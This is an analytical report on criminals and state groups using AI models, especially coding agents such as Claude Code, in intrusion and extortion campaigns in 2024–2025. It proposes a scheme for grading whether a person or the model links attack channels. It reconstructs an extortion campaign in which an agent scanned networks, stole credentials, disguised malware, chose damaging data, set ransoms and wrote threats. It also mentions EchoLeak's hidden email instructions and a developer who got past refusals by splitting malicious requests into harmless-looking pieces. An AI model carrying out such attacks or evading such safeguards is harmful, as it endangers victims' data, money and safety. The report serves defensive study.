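# AI models in intrusion and extortion campaigns, 2024–2025: what the threat reports show about AI linking attack channels

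## The reports and the background needed to read them

In 2024 and 2025, the companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, published accounts of criminals and state hacking groups using those models in attacks on computer networks. Security firms and public bodies published their own. Each account is a threat report, meaning an organisation's public description of malicious activity, some of which it has seen. The early reports describe hackers who asked a chatbot to translate a paper or find the mistake in a script. By late 2025, the reports describe models that ran commands inside victims' networks. The cases include an extortion campaign against perhaps 17 organisations and an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

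People were doing most of these jobs long before AI models were, so attacks carried out without AI are the baseline for judging everything the reports credit to AI.

### How a data extortion attack runs

Data extortion means stealing data and demanding payment not to publish or sell it. It grew out of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. The *StopRansomware Guide*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls attacks that combine encryption with a threat to publish "double extortion" and adds that some attackers now skip the encryption. *Out of the Crypt*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers encrypted files in 78% of the firm's extortion cases in 2025, down from roughly 90% or more in each of the previous four years. A company with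 good backups doesn't need to buy a key, but it may still fear the fines and lawsuits that follow a leak.

Most attacks begin without a particular victim in mind. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, describes how they usually start. Criminals scan the internet for business equipment with known, unpatched flaws, or they buy passwords that malware has stolen from people's browsers, typically for under $100. Access brokers then work out whose network it is. They check that a stolen login works, estimate how many machines it could reach, look up what the company is worth and sell the access for thousands of dollars.

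Other groups get in by deceiving people. Coveware handles extortion cases for victims, and its quarterly review *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) ranks phishing and similar deception as the most common way attackers got in during the second quarter of 2026.

Once inside, the attackers give themselves wider permissions, map the network and move from one compromised computer to others (lateral movement). Then they copy data out. Coveware saw lateral movement and data theft in 76% of that quarter's cases each. The attackers do much of this with ordinary administration tools and cloud storage, so it can look like normal office traffic.

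The next step is data triage, which means sorting the stolen data to find what is valuable or damaging. A leak from LockBit, for years one of the largest ransomware groups, shows how criminals did this. An intruder published the group's internal database in May 2025, and Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) analysed 51 negotiation chats from it in *Inside LockBit*. On several occasions the attackers pointed to the victims' own insurance contracts and said the policy would cover the ransom. In another chat they cited the victim's bank statements. Castaño and colleagues conclude that the group searched for these documents and used them to set its demands. Threat reports in which an AI model sets a ransom from the victim's accounts therefore describe a task that extortionists were already doing.

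The chats follow a rough sequence of opening demand, free sample decryption, haggling and threats. A victim may hire a professional negotiator. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware economy, reports that the larger negotiating firms probably run or work with trading desks that can buy a large sum in cryptocurrency directly. Castaño and colleagues also traced the payments from the 19 funded addresses that they took from the chats. For 16 of these addresses, between 19% and 20% of the sum went to an address belonging to LockBit's management. The rest presumably went to the person who had carried out the attack, and much of it passed through cryptocurrency exchanges.

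Most victims of pure data theft do not pay. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* cites Coveware's figure that 19% paid in the third quarter of 2025, and the share had fallen to 15% by the second quarter of 2026. The median payment across all of Coveware's cases in that later quarter was $150,000. Victims who pay get only a promise that their data will be deleted. After police took down LockBit's systems in February 2024, it emerged that the group had kept data it had promised to delete.

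The 80/20 split reflects how ransomware criminals divide the work. In the most common arrangement, ransomware as a service, a core group writes the software and runs the negotiation portal and the leak site, where it publishes the data of victims who refuse to pay. Affiliates break in, steal the data and usually negotiate, in return for a share of the ransom. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, describes the same division and adds IT support staff. Conti kept more of the work in-house and, according to the NCSC, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. So many people take part that, according to the NCSC, it is often impossible to attribute an incident to one responsible actor. The core group can also be unsure who carried out an attack. When an affiliate attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, LockBit at first denied responsibility and changed its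 account only after finding out which affiliate had done it.

An ordinary extortion attack already uses more than one channel. It may start with a phone call, continue inside a computer network, return to people as a threat and end in a cryptocurrency account. Some attacks also reach victims' offices and homes. Coveware describes members of Silent Ransom, a group that preys on law firms, walking into offices dressed as IT staff and copying files from the machines. Unit 42 tracks another group that pressures victims by making false emergency calls to send armed police to employees' homes or workplaces. Neither firm attributes any part of these tactics to AI.

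### Chatbots and coding agents

A chatbot answers in text, so an attacker who asks it for a script has to copy the script out of the chat window, run it elsewhere and paste any error message back in. Attackers were still working this way in March 2025, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

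A coding agent copies and runs code itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The tools are ordinary programs for tasks such as reading a file, searching a folder or running a command in a terminal.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small agent called Ark in order to document the mechanism. It works like this:

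1. The agent program assembles a message from its standing instructions, the user's task and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with a request for one action, such as reading a certain file.
3. The program carries out that action on the local computer and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the enlarged record back to the model, which keeps no memory between requests, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches a set limit.

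In Ark this loop takes 18 lines of code, and the whole agent takes fewer than 1,500. Most of the agent's ability comes from the model. Valente first tried two freely downloadable models, which had trouble keeping to the required format. After Valente switched to a commercial model, Ark solved 8 of 10 small programming tasks.

Claude Code, the coding agent used in both campaigns, has the same basic design but is a far larger product. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that without tools the model can only respond with text, but with them it can do anything its user could do from the command line. Users can connect it to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They can also write a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. Users choose how closely to supervise it. In the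 manual setting, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command; other settings let it do some or most of this without asking.

That last choice matters for anyone reading a threat report, because "the AI ran the command" is true whether the operator, the human who directs the model, approved each command or typed one sentence and left the model to work unsupervised.

### What each publisher can see

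An AI company can see a customer's account, the requests and the model's replies, but not what the customer does with a chatbot's replies elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked for innocuous-looking pieces of code when ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests. OpenAI thought it likely that the developer assembled them into working malware, but it could not verify anything that happened off its platform. A company can see more when a customer uses a coding agent, because the result of every command goes back to the model. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company has a record of what an attacker found as well as what the attacker asked. The company has nothing to inspect when someone runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

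Security firms examine victims' machines and the malware left on them, and they monitor leak sites and criminal forums. They see little of what attackers do on their own computers. A command in a victim's log can look the same whether a person or an AI agent issued it, so an investigator may handle an AI-assisted break-in without knowing that AI was involved. Malware that queries a model while running is an exception, because the sample can reveal the use of AI. Each firm also sees mainly the attacks on its own customers.

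Police and other public bodies have complaints, payment trails and sometimes the criminals' own equipment. Britain's National Crime Agency tied a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $95 million to the head of Conti. But official data are also incomplete. The NCSC warns that counts drawn from leak sites leave out victims who paid, and a victim who pays and doesn't file a complaint may not appear in any public figure.

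Publishers do share information with each other. For the first reports, in February 2024, Microsoft traced the infrastructure of known hacking groups and passed its findings to OpenAI, which looked for matching accounts. In 2025 OpenAI connected a cluster of Chinese-language accounts to a campaign that two security firms had described, partly because one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The links are often weaker. OpenAI found that some Korean-language accounts overlapped with attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea described by the security firm Trellix, but it found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in those attacks, and it would not independently say who was behind the accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different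 AI models at different stages of their work. No single publisher sees the whole operation, and publishers are most likely to miss the points where one part of an attack leads into another.

### From advice to commands, February 2024 to November 2025

The main reports of the period, in order of publication, are these:

- 14 February 2024: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five state-linked groups that had used its models for research, translation, debugging and basic code.
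- 14 February 2024: Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) covered the same five groups and concluded that they were treating AI as "another productivity tool".
- 30 May 2024: OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) dealt with propaganda campaigns, which had gained no significant audience through its services.
- 9 October 2024: OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) took in both state-linked hackers and covert influence operations in a year of many elections.
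- 29 January 2025: Google found government-backed groups using its Gemini assistant mainly for reconnaissance, research into software flaws and writing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025).
- February 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent surveillance operation and a producer of Spanish-language propaganda, both apparently from China.
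- 23 April 2025: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) presented cases that, in the summary of the AI Incident Database's *Claude AI models*, ranged from an influence service with over 100 social media bots to recruitment fraud and malware development.
- August 2025: Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) announced that models were now performing attacks as well as advising on them, with the extortion campaign as its leading case.
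- October 2025: OpenAI reported that the attackers it had banned were fitting AI into their existing ways of working and had gained no novel capability from it.
- 5 November 2025: Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported malware in active use that drew on AI to change its behaviour while running.
- November 2025: Anthropic published the espionage case, which Klein called the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, although people had built the framework around the model and checked its results.

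The reports move from describing models that wrote text for a person to use towards describing models that ran commands themselves. This shift is less steady than the dates suggest. OpenAI's October report came two months after Anthropic's August report but is much more like the reports of 2024. Both accounts can be accurate, because the two companies were describing different customers on different products. The dates in the list also show when publishers reported a practice, which may be well after attackers adopted it.

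The move to running commands also leaves open whether the reports show AI joining separate kinds of attack or only speeding up the steps within one. A model that scans for weak machines, breaks into one and copies its files has performed several stages of an attack, but all of them take place within computer networks. Finishing those stages in an afternoon instead of a fortnight makes an attacker more dangerous without changing the kind of attack. A model would be joining separate kinds of attack if it used something it had found in the network to frighten a particular person or to get into a bank account, which until now has required a human to see the connection and act on it.

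## Deciding what would count as AI linking attack channels

Whether an AI model has joined separate kinds of attack depends on where one kind ends and the next begins, and on whether the model or a person connected them. Security firms and standards bodies have defined "blended" and "multi-channel" attacks, but for other purposes. We devised the test below for reading threat reports, and it is not an industry standard.

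### Stages and channels

A channel is a route by which an attack works. There are four:

- computer networks, including cloud services, mailboxes and work logins
- people, whom the attacker deceives or threatens through any medium
- money and accounts, meaning bank accounts, payment systems and cryptocurrency wallets
- the physical world

A stage is one step of an attack, and a single channel can include many stages. Scanning a network, gaining access and stealing data are three stages in the network channel. If the attacker then quotes a stolen file in a phone call to frighten the finance director, the attack has moved to a second channel, which targets people.

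The 2025 espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group responsible, shows how much an attacker can do without linking attack channels. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group had Claude Code chain reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft into one operation. It counts 30 techniques serving 13 of the 14 attacker goals in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, which has no entry for orchestration itself. The four stages it names all take place within computer networks.

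Another common measure is the share of the work that AI did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a developer's account of an intrusion in which attackers automated 80–90% of the effort and people stepped in only at critical decision points. This share doesn't measure whether AI made a crossing, since a 90% automated attack can stay inside the network and a crossing might be the only step AI carried out in a mostly manual attack.

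### Hand-offs and their grades

A hand-off occurs when something gained in one channel is used in another. A draft ransom note doesn't count as a hand-off until it reaches the victim, because nobody has been threatened before then. Each hand-off gets one of three grades, depending on who made it.

| Grade | Who makes the crossing | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-carried | A human, even if AI worked on both sides | Traces of the human step, such as stolen text pasted into a new session or a login from the operator's own machine |
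| Model-carried | The AI, because the operator asked for it | A log of the AI's action and the instruction that asked for it |
| Model-chosen | The AI, which also decided on it | A log of the action, every instruction the operator had given, and timestamps placing the action before any request for it |

"Chosen" here means that the step first appears in the model's output and not in anything the operator supplied. It implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

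The last grade, a model-chosen link, is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the operator didn't request the link. If even one line in the operator's file of standing instructions requests it, the link is model-carried instead. The same is true if the operator wrote the program around the model to send a message whenever a mailbox has been copied. Approval also counts as a request, because an operator who agrees when an agent asks permission to make a payment has made the decision.

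When an order is broad, the classification depends on whether it names the channel. An order to take money from any account within reach does, so a payment that follows is model-carried even if the agent picked the account. But if the order is only to damage a company, and the agent responds by emptying the company's bank account, the agent has selected the crossing. This distinction matters for the 2025 extortion campaign, for which Anthropic published a simulated session summary. The operator's requests in that summary include converting access into money and setting up extortion contact through anonymous channels. Under such requests, a move from stolen files to a threat is model-carried at most, no matter how much of the wording and pricing the model worked out.

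Public accounts rarely contain enough information to apply the rule. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator needs to explain an agent's behaviour: its standing instructions, the user's instructions, outside material it read, its reasoning traces (the working it writes out before acting), its actions, timestamps and details of its tools. They find that existing public databases of AI incidents lack these key items. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to pinpoint why the assistant complied.

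Reasoning traces help only as supporting evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. Developers also keep these records for a limited time, if at all. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default.

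Incomplete evidence can still support a minimum grade. If a log shows an agent carrying a result from one channel to another but the agent's instructions have not been published, the link is at least model-carried. If a threat report shows AI used in two channels but does not include how the result got from one to the other, the link has no grade.

### Proposals and actions

An AI can also suggest a link between channels without making it. Anthropic describes "profit plans" that Claude wrote for the extortionist, which proposed options including blackmailing the organisation, selling its data and extorting individuals whose details were in the files. The link is operator-carried if the operator reads the plan and contacts an individual personally, and model-carried if the agent makes contact on the operator's instruction.

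Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, draws a similar line in a six-level scale of autonomy for security tools, adapted from those for self-driving cars. At Level 2 the AI plans and a human carries out every action. From Level 3 the AI can run whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios. The scale rates a whole system, but a single operation can contain hand-offs of every grade.

### An invented example

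Suppose a criminal uses a coding agent to attack a construction firm's network. The agent copies the firm's mailboxes and personnel files, and four hand-offs follow.

1. **Stolen mail to deceptive message (networks to people).** The operator tells the agent to pose as one of the firm's suppliers and write to the accounts clerk. The agent finds a real unpaid invoice in the stolen mail, builds a message around it and sends it. This link is model-carried. Had the operator picked out the invoice, pasted it into a chatbot and sent the resulting message by hand, the link would be operator-carried, even though AI had stolen the mail and written the text.
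2. **Reply to login (people to networks).** The clerk's reply contains a password for the firm's accounting system. It arrives in a mailbox that only the operator reads, and the operator types the password in. This link is operator-carried. It would be model-carried if the operator had told the agent to watch the mailbox and use any password that came.
3. **Login to payment (networks to money).** The operator now tells the agent to copy the client list from the accounting system. The agent copies it, finds that the clerk's login can also approve payments, and sends money to an account whose details are in the operator's files. Nobody had mentioned payments, so this link is model-chosen. One earlier line telling the agent to take any money it could reach would make it model-carried.
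4. **Address to doorstep (networks to the physical world).** While sorting the personnel files, the agent finds the director's home address and suggests a visit. The operator sends an accomplice to the house to threaten the director. The AI proposed this crossing and a human made it, so the link is operator-carried. If the agent had hired the visitor itself, unasked, the link would be model-chosen.

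The model chose only one of the four links, and a reader would need the operator's complete instructions to confirm that one. A news story could still fairly describe the whole sequence as an AI-driven attack that ran from a break-in to a threat at someone's door.

### How published definitions differ

Older definitions of a blended attack are based on the use of multiple methods. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as "a hostile action to spread malicious code via multiple methods". The international standard ISO/IEC 27032, as quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Blended Attack*, refers to combining attack methods to maximise the damage and the speed of contagion. A computer worm that spreads through both email and shared folders would fit either definition, even though it uses only the network channel.

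*Blended Threats* (Jabbour, 2018) comes closer, defining a blended attack as deliberate action that harms both cyber and physical systems. Malware that shuts down a factory's safety equipment meets this definition, and it would also pass the home-made test because it crosses from networks to the physical world. But the first three hand-offs against the building firm would not meet Jabbour's definition, because they harm no physical system.

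Security companies use the vocabulary more loosely. CrowdStrike's *Defeating BLOCKADE SPIDER* (2025) uses "cross-domain" for attacks that move among individual machines, cloud services and the systems that manage logins. In its main case, a ransomware group came in through a remote-access device, stole credentials and reached the victim's cloud systems. This report treats all of that as one channel. "Multi-channel" can be an even looser term. ITPro's *The inbox is no longer the only frontline*, which covers campaigns that combine email with the workplace chat program Microsoft Teams, reports that 17.38% of attacks through Teams were multi-channel. Computer Weekly reports that the security firm LevelBlue counted more than 5,000 "dual-channel" attacks in 2025, in which fraudsters tried to move an email conversation elsewhere, in 66% of cases to text messages. A fraudster who switches from email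 to text messages is still deceiving the same person, so these figures can't be used as counts of crossings.

None of these definitions depends on whether a human or an AI linked the channels, so a count of blended attacks would stay the same if AI took over every hand-off from human criminals.

### Why defenders may not see a link

Organisations usually divide their defences roughly by channel, with one team watching the network, another looking for fraud and a third handling physical security. ProSight's *As Threats Converge, Banks Rethink Fraud-Cyber Cooperation* quotes Lawrence Zelvin, head of the financial crimes unit at the Canadian bank BMO, on what commonly happens after a criminal takes over a customer's account. The cyber team resets the password, the fraud team investigates the transactions and a branch deals with the complaint. That can produce three cases about one event which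 "never comes together". Many institutions use 10 to 12 case systems for the same event.

The teams also disagree about what counts as a problem, so the team receiving a hand-off may not recognize evidence that it is coming. Larry Trittschuh, a security practitioner, told the same panel that his group had used shared phone numbers, email addresses and registration patterns to find accounts it believed criminals had prepared for fraud. The fraud team put the accounts through its usual review and saw no fraud, because no money had moved yet. Trittschuh's group wanted the accounts closed before any did.

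Banks have begun to work on this. FS-ISAC's *Leveling Up*, a white paper from the financial sector's information-sharing body, proposes a method for pooling information that may be held separately by cybersecurity, fraud and anti-money-laundering teams. MITRE, which runs ATT&CK, built on that work in its Fight Fraud Framework, or F3. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) explain in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* that ATT&CK lacked two of the fraudster's goals: "positioning", which covers preparing accounts or data after getting in, and "monetization", or turning stolen assets into usable funds. F3 adds both, so analysts can follow an incident from the break-in to the cash-out. In a foreword to the design paper, *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, writes that passing cases between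 groups creates gaps that criminals readily exploit, and that an isolated problem can grow into a serious attack within hours.

F3 covers only incidents that include a cyber technique and have effects the institution can see, and its first release deals with financial fraud as banks experience it. It covers the payment from the building firm, but probably not the threat at the director's door.

In the invented case, the four hand-offs would also leave traces with different organisations. The firm's network staff might notice the copied mailboxes. The clerk has an ordinary-looking message from a supplier, the bank has a payment approved with a valid login, and the police have a report of a stranger at a house. The AI company may have the agent's commands, but not the password the operator typed in or the instructions to the accomplice. Even a defender who connects all four events could not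 tell from them which links the AI made.

The grade of link affects what defenders can do. A human who carries each result from one channel to the next needs time to read and act. That limits how many victims one operator can handle, and it may give the bank a few hours to respond after the first network alarm. A model-carried link can shorten that delay and be repeated across many victims at once, but the AI company can still look for the instruction to make it. A model-chosen link involves no such instruction, so the company has to catch the action or train the model not to take it.

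## Reconstructing the extortion campaign against 17 organisations

The leading case in Anthropic's August 2025 report is much like the invented attack on the construction firm, except that outsiders can't read what the operator told the agent. The operator, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, used Claude Code to break into organisations' networks, copy their records and demand payment for keeping them private. The operator did not encrypt the victims' files.

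Anthropic describes a single cybercriminal, and Gizmodo reports Klein saying that the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States. *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (Field, 2025), in The Verge, refers instead to a "cybercrime ring", although it also reports Klein telling Field that one person can now do what used to take a team. "Vibe hacking" plays on "vibe coding", which means producing software by describing it in ordinary language; in this campaign, the operator described an attack and the agent did the technical work.

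The dates of the attacks are uncertain. Anthropic's report, published on 27 August 2025, placed them in "just the last month", while The Hacker News (2025) dates them to July. But Anthropic's later report on GTG-1002, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), states that the company had identified the extortion activity in June. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the August report, states that Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. If both statements are right, the attacks probably took place in May and June, and "the last month" was out of date when the report appeared.

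Anthropic illustrated the case with samples of the operator's standing instructions, a summary of the operator's requests, an analysis of one hacked institution, a profit plan and a ransom note, all labelled as simulated. In the announcement, Anthropic says its threat intelligence team created the plan and the note for demonstration. In the full report, Anthropic captions the same note "simulated custom ransom note generated by Claude after analyzing extracted files". Someone who reads only that caption could take the note for Claude's own writing with the names removed. The samples are reasonable evidence of the kinds of request and output Anthropic found, but not of the exact wording or the order of events.

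### What the operator wrote in advance

GTG-2002 put its working method in Claude Code's file of standing instructions so that it didn't have to repeat it for every victim. Anthropic says the file contained detailed attack methods and a scheme for prioritising targets. The sample has headings for connecting to a network, listing its users, stealing credentials and finding further accounts, and a seven-step checklist for each new network, from reconnaissance to persistence (a lasting way back in). The operator asked the agent to keep logs and communicate in Russian.

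This file let the agent treat each network in much the same way while adapting to its layout and defences. Anthropic says this arrangement helped Claude keep track of stolen credentials, move through networks and adjust the extortion strategy as it analysed the data.

The printed headings cover only the network side of the attack, not ransoms, threats or data triage. Anthropic abbreviated the sample, so the original file may have covered these too. The operator may instead have typed those requests separately during each session.

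Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says the operation still relied on Claude Code for tactical and strategic decisions about how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word a demand so that it would frighten its readers. In a company video about the report (transcript on Hugging Face), the investigators say the operator also encouraged the agent to use whatever knowledge it had and to keep trying until it succeeded. The operator's instructions therefore gave the agent freedom to improvise. Anthropic's announcement likewise says that Claude "was allowed to" make such decisions. The Hacker News writes that Claude made the decisions "on its own", but also that the operation allowed Claude to decide which data to take.

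### From scanning to stolen records

According to the investigators in the Hugging Face transcript, GTG-2002 looked for organisations with a certain type of VPN, the software through which staff reach an office network from outside. The operator may already have had passwords for these systems or expected to be able to guess them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN entry points and wrote tools that sorted the results by country and technology. It says Claude Code found vulnerable systems at "high success rates" but does not give a figure. Selecting victims by their VPN explains why they have so little else in common. They include government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor.

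Anthropic's account of the break-ins describes Claude Code as both acting and advising. It says Claude Code scanned the networks, identified the most important servers and extracted several sets of credentials, as an agent would. But it summarises the AI's role at this stage as operational support, including "guidance" on gaining wider permissions and moving between machines, which a chatbot could have given to a person who then did the work. The investigators are less ambiguous in the video, where they say it was as if Claude were at the keyboard while the operator "would gently nudge" it.

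The operator also provided some of the access. In the sample summary, the agent's task is to breach corporate systems with "supplied access details", and Anthropic later wrote that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs. So the agent may have entered some networks using access that the operator had already gained or bought, as many extortionists do.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code also produced disguised tools at the operator's request. It altered an existing program to make it harder for security software to detect, wrote a replacement and made malicious programs look like ordinary software. When early versions failed, it supplied alternatives.

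The agent then copied out data, including social security numbers, bank account details, patient information and documents covered by US export controls on weapons technology. In the video, the investigators use one victim, a church, to show how the agent worked inside a network. After getting in through the VPN, the agent looked for machines likely to hold sensitive data, such as those of administrators and financial staff, and collected financial information from them. It also found the names of the church's members and donors.

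### From stolen records to a ransom note

Claude Code sorted through the stolen data to find what could make money. It extracted thousands of individual records containing personal identifiers, addresses, and financial and medical information. LockBit's attackers had searched stolen files for the same purpose, but using an agent to do the search was new.

Alex Moix, one of the investigators, describes the attack on the church in the Hugging Face transcript. He says that once Claude had finished collecting data, the operator asked it to analyse what it had collected and develop an extortion scheme. Claude picked out the donor records and suggested threatening to reveal who the donors were and how much they gave, reasoning that the church might pay to protect its parishioners.

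The agent used at least two measures to set a ransom. According to the investigators, it estimated what the stolen data would sell for on criminal markets and then suggested an amount. It also examined financial details to work out how much the victim could realistically pay. These measures can give very different results, because a rich organisation may hold data that no criminal would buy. The sample ransom note instead presents the demand as a fraction of what the victim stands to lose. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agent weighed these figures.

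Field, citing Anthropic, writes that the cybercriminals worked out what the data was worth, but both the report and the video attribute the calculation to Claude.

In the sample analysis of a government financial institution, the agent lists points to use in negotiation: the victim's status as a government body, the number of customers exposed, the risk of regulatory penalties, the political consequences and the threat to its operating licence. It then gives a ransom amount, a deadline and a promise to delete the data on payment.

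Claude Code also wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic says they contained exact financial figures, employee numbers and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The sample note addresses a defence contractor's executives by name and lists weapons specifications, bank login details and employees' tax numbers and home addresses. The attacker threatens to inform export-control agencies, tax authorities, competitors and journalists unless the company pays, and offers to destroy the data and even provide a security assessment in return for payment. The notes appeared on victims' machines at startup.

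The table divides each stage between the agent and the operator, drawing on the report, its samples and the video.

| Stage | What Anthropic says the AI did | What the operator supplied | What Anthropic leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Scanned thousands of VPN entry points and sorted the results | The type of equipment to look for | Who picked the victims from the results |
| Access and credential theft | Mapped networks, extracted credentials and gave guidance on moving between machines | Some access details and a file of methods | How often the agent acted and how often it only advised |
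| Disguised tools | Wrote and disguised malicious programs, with alternatives when early versions failed | The request to disguise them | Whether the alternatives worked, and against how many victims |
| Data theft | Copied out personal, financial, medical and defence records | A request for confidential records | How much data left each network |
| Data triage | Sorted thousands of individual records by their use for making money | A request to analyse the data | Whether anyone checked the agent's selection |
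| Setting the ransom | Valued the data, studied the victim's finances and suggested a sum | A request for an extortion scheme | Whether the operator changed the sum |
| Writing the notes | Wrote threats specific to each victim, with deadlines and contact addresses | A request for anonymous extortion contact | Whether the operator edited the text |
| Displaying the notes | Made notes in a format that the victims' machines could display | Not stated | Who put the notes on the machines, and on how many |

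### What the figures count

Anthropic describes the campaign as "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations" in a month, so the true number may be higher, and some of the 17 may have suffered no harm. Other accounts are firmer. The announcement says the operator "targeted" at least 17 organisations, an investigator says in the video that the operator "hit about 17", and The Japan Times (2025) reports that the scheme "impacted" at least 17.

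These verbs describe different things, so the figure of 17 can't be treated as a count of break-ins or of ransom notes. An attacker can target an organisation without getting in, or steal its data without sending a demand. In the sample analysis of the financial institution, the agent lists several companies as "abandoned targets". If the real sessions had similar entries, the operator gave up on some organisations, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it included them in the total.

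The ransom figures, which are all amounts demanded rather than paid, also conflict. Anthropic's account of the notes gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but its summary of the case describes demands "occasionally exceeding $500,000", and its announcement says they "sometimes" did. The range may leave out a few unusually large demands, or one of the passages may be imprecise. The Japan Times printed only the range, while Field mentioned only demands above $500,000.

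The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that increased over time. These deadlines left organisations very little time to find out what the intruder had copied. The sample note gives the victim an inventory of the stolen files and offers some of them as proof.

### The profit plan

The sample profit plan in Anthropic's report opens with an inventory of the data: the organisation's budget, cash and investments, its employees' pay, and a donor list with contact details and giving histories. Four options follow:

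- Direct extortion: demand cryptocurrency from the organisation and threaten to publish salaries, sell the donor data and report the organisation to regulators. The plan estimates the chance of success.
- Data sales: sell the donor information, financial documents and contact database to other criminals. The plan puts a price on the material and calculates a "guaranteed" revenue.
- Individual targeting: demand money from major donors one by one and threaten to disclose their donations. The plan gives a price range per person and a possible total.
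- A layered approach: extort the organisation, sell the data if it refuses, and target individuals at the same time.

The plan recommends starting with the organisation and turning to other sources of money later. It also recommends acting quickly, because the victim might detect the intrusion.

Anthropic reports only direct extortion being carried out. It describes ransom notes on victims' machines, which establish that the operation threatened organisations. It mentions no advertisement, buyer or sale of the stolen data, and no message to any donor, patient or employee. The layered approach would have required combining at least two of direct extortion, data sales and contact with individuals.

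Parts of the layered approach do appear in the sample ransom note. It lists steps that would follow on a schedule if the defence contractor missed the deadline, including exposing personal data, giving files to competitors and committing financial fraud. But the sender could make these threats without meaning to carry them out, and Anthropic does not report that any of these steps happened.

Readers also can't follow one victim from plan to payment. The sample plan concerns an organisation with donors, the sample note a defence contractor, and the sample analysis a government financial institution. The plan would fit the church from the video, but Anthropic doesn't say they are the same victim. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the operator followed the agent's recommendation in any particular case.

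Extorting individuals would have changed the scale of the campaign most. The agent had extracted thousands of personal records, so targeting even a small share of those people could have produced more victims than the 17 organisations. An agent that can write a separate extortion note for each company could presumably do the same for each donor. Judging by the published evidence, this option was planned but not carried out.

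### Grading the hand-offs

The step from stolen records to ransom sum is graded model-carried because Claude read the financial data and derived the sum from it. Moix says Claude did so after the operator asked for an extortion scheme. Both claims rest on Anthropic's description, because the company published neither the log nor the request. Field's article implies that the operator worked out the sum personally, which would change the grade to operator-carried, but Anthropic's own accounts are consistent on this point.

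Strictly speaking, the sum is only preparation, because the crossing from the network to people is complete only when the demand reaches a victim.

The step from ransom amount to threat is harder to grade. Claude wrote the ransom notes, which appeared on victims' screens, but Anthropic doesn't say who put them there. A few lines after crediting Claude with writing the notes, Anthropic says that "the actor created ransom notes" for the compromised systems, so "the actor" there seems to mean the operator and Claude together.

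There are good reasons to think the agent placed the notes. It was already running commands on those machines, and it had produced the notes in the format in which they appeared. Klein also told Field that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". If that is literally true, the agent delivered the threats as well, and the link is model-carried. But Klein was summarising a whole campaign for a journalist and could easily have left out that an operator copied the finished notes onto the machines by hand. The link is therefore model-carried at most and could be operator-carried. A logged command showing how a note was placed would settle the question.

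Anthropic's samples suggest that the agent could also have made a new hand-off, from networks to financial accounts. Its analysis of the financial institution lists making financial transactions among the things its access allowed, and the note to the defence contractor claims the ability to send wire transfers. Anthropic reports no transfer, so this hand-off can't be graded. The hand-off from people to money can't be graded either. The notes gave victims an address to write to, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone wrote, who answered or whether the AI took part in any bargaining.

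### Whether the AI chose extortion

The operator seems to have made the decision to commit extortion, even though the model chose which data to steal and how to frighten its owner. In the sample summary of the operator's requests, two of the nine concern how to profit from the break-in.

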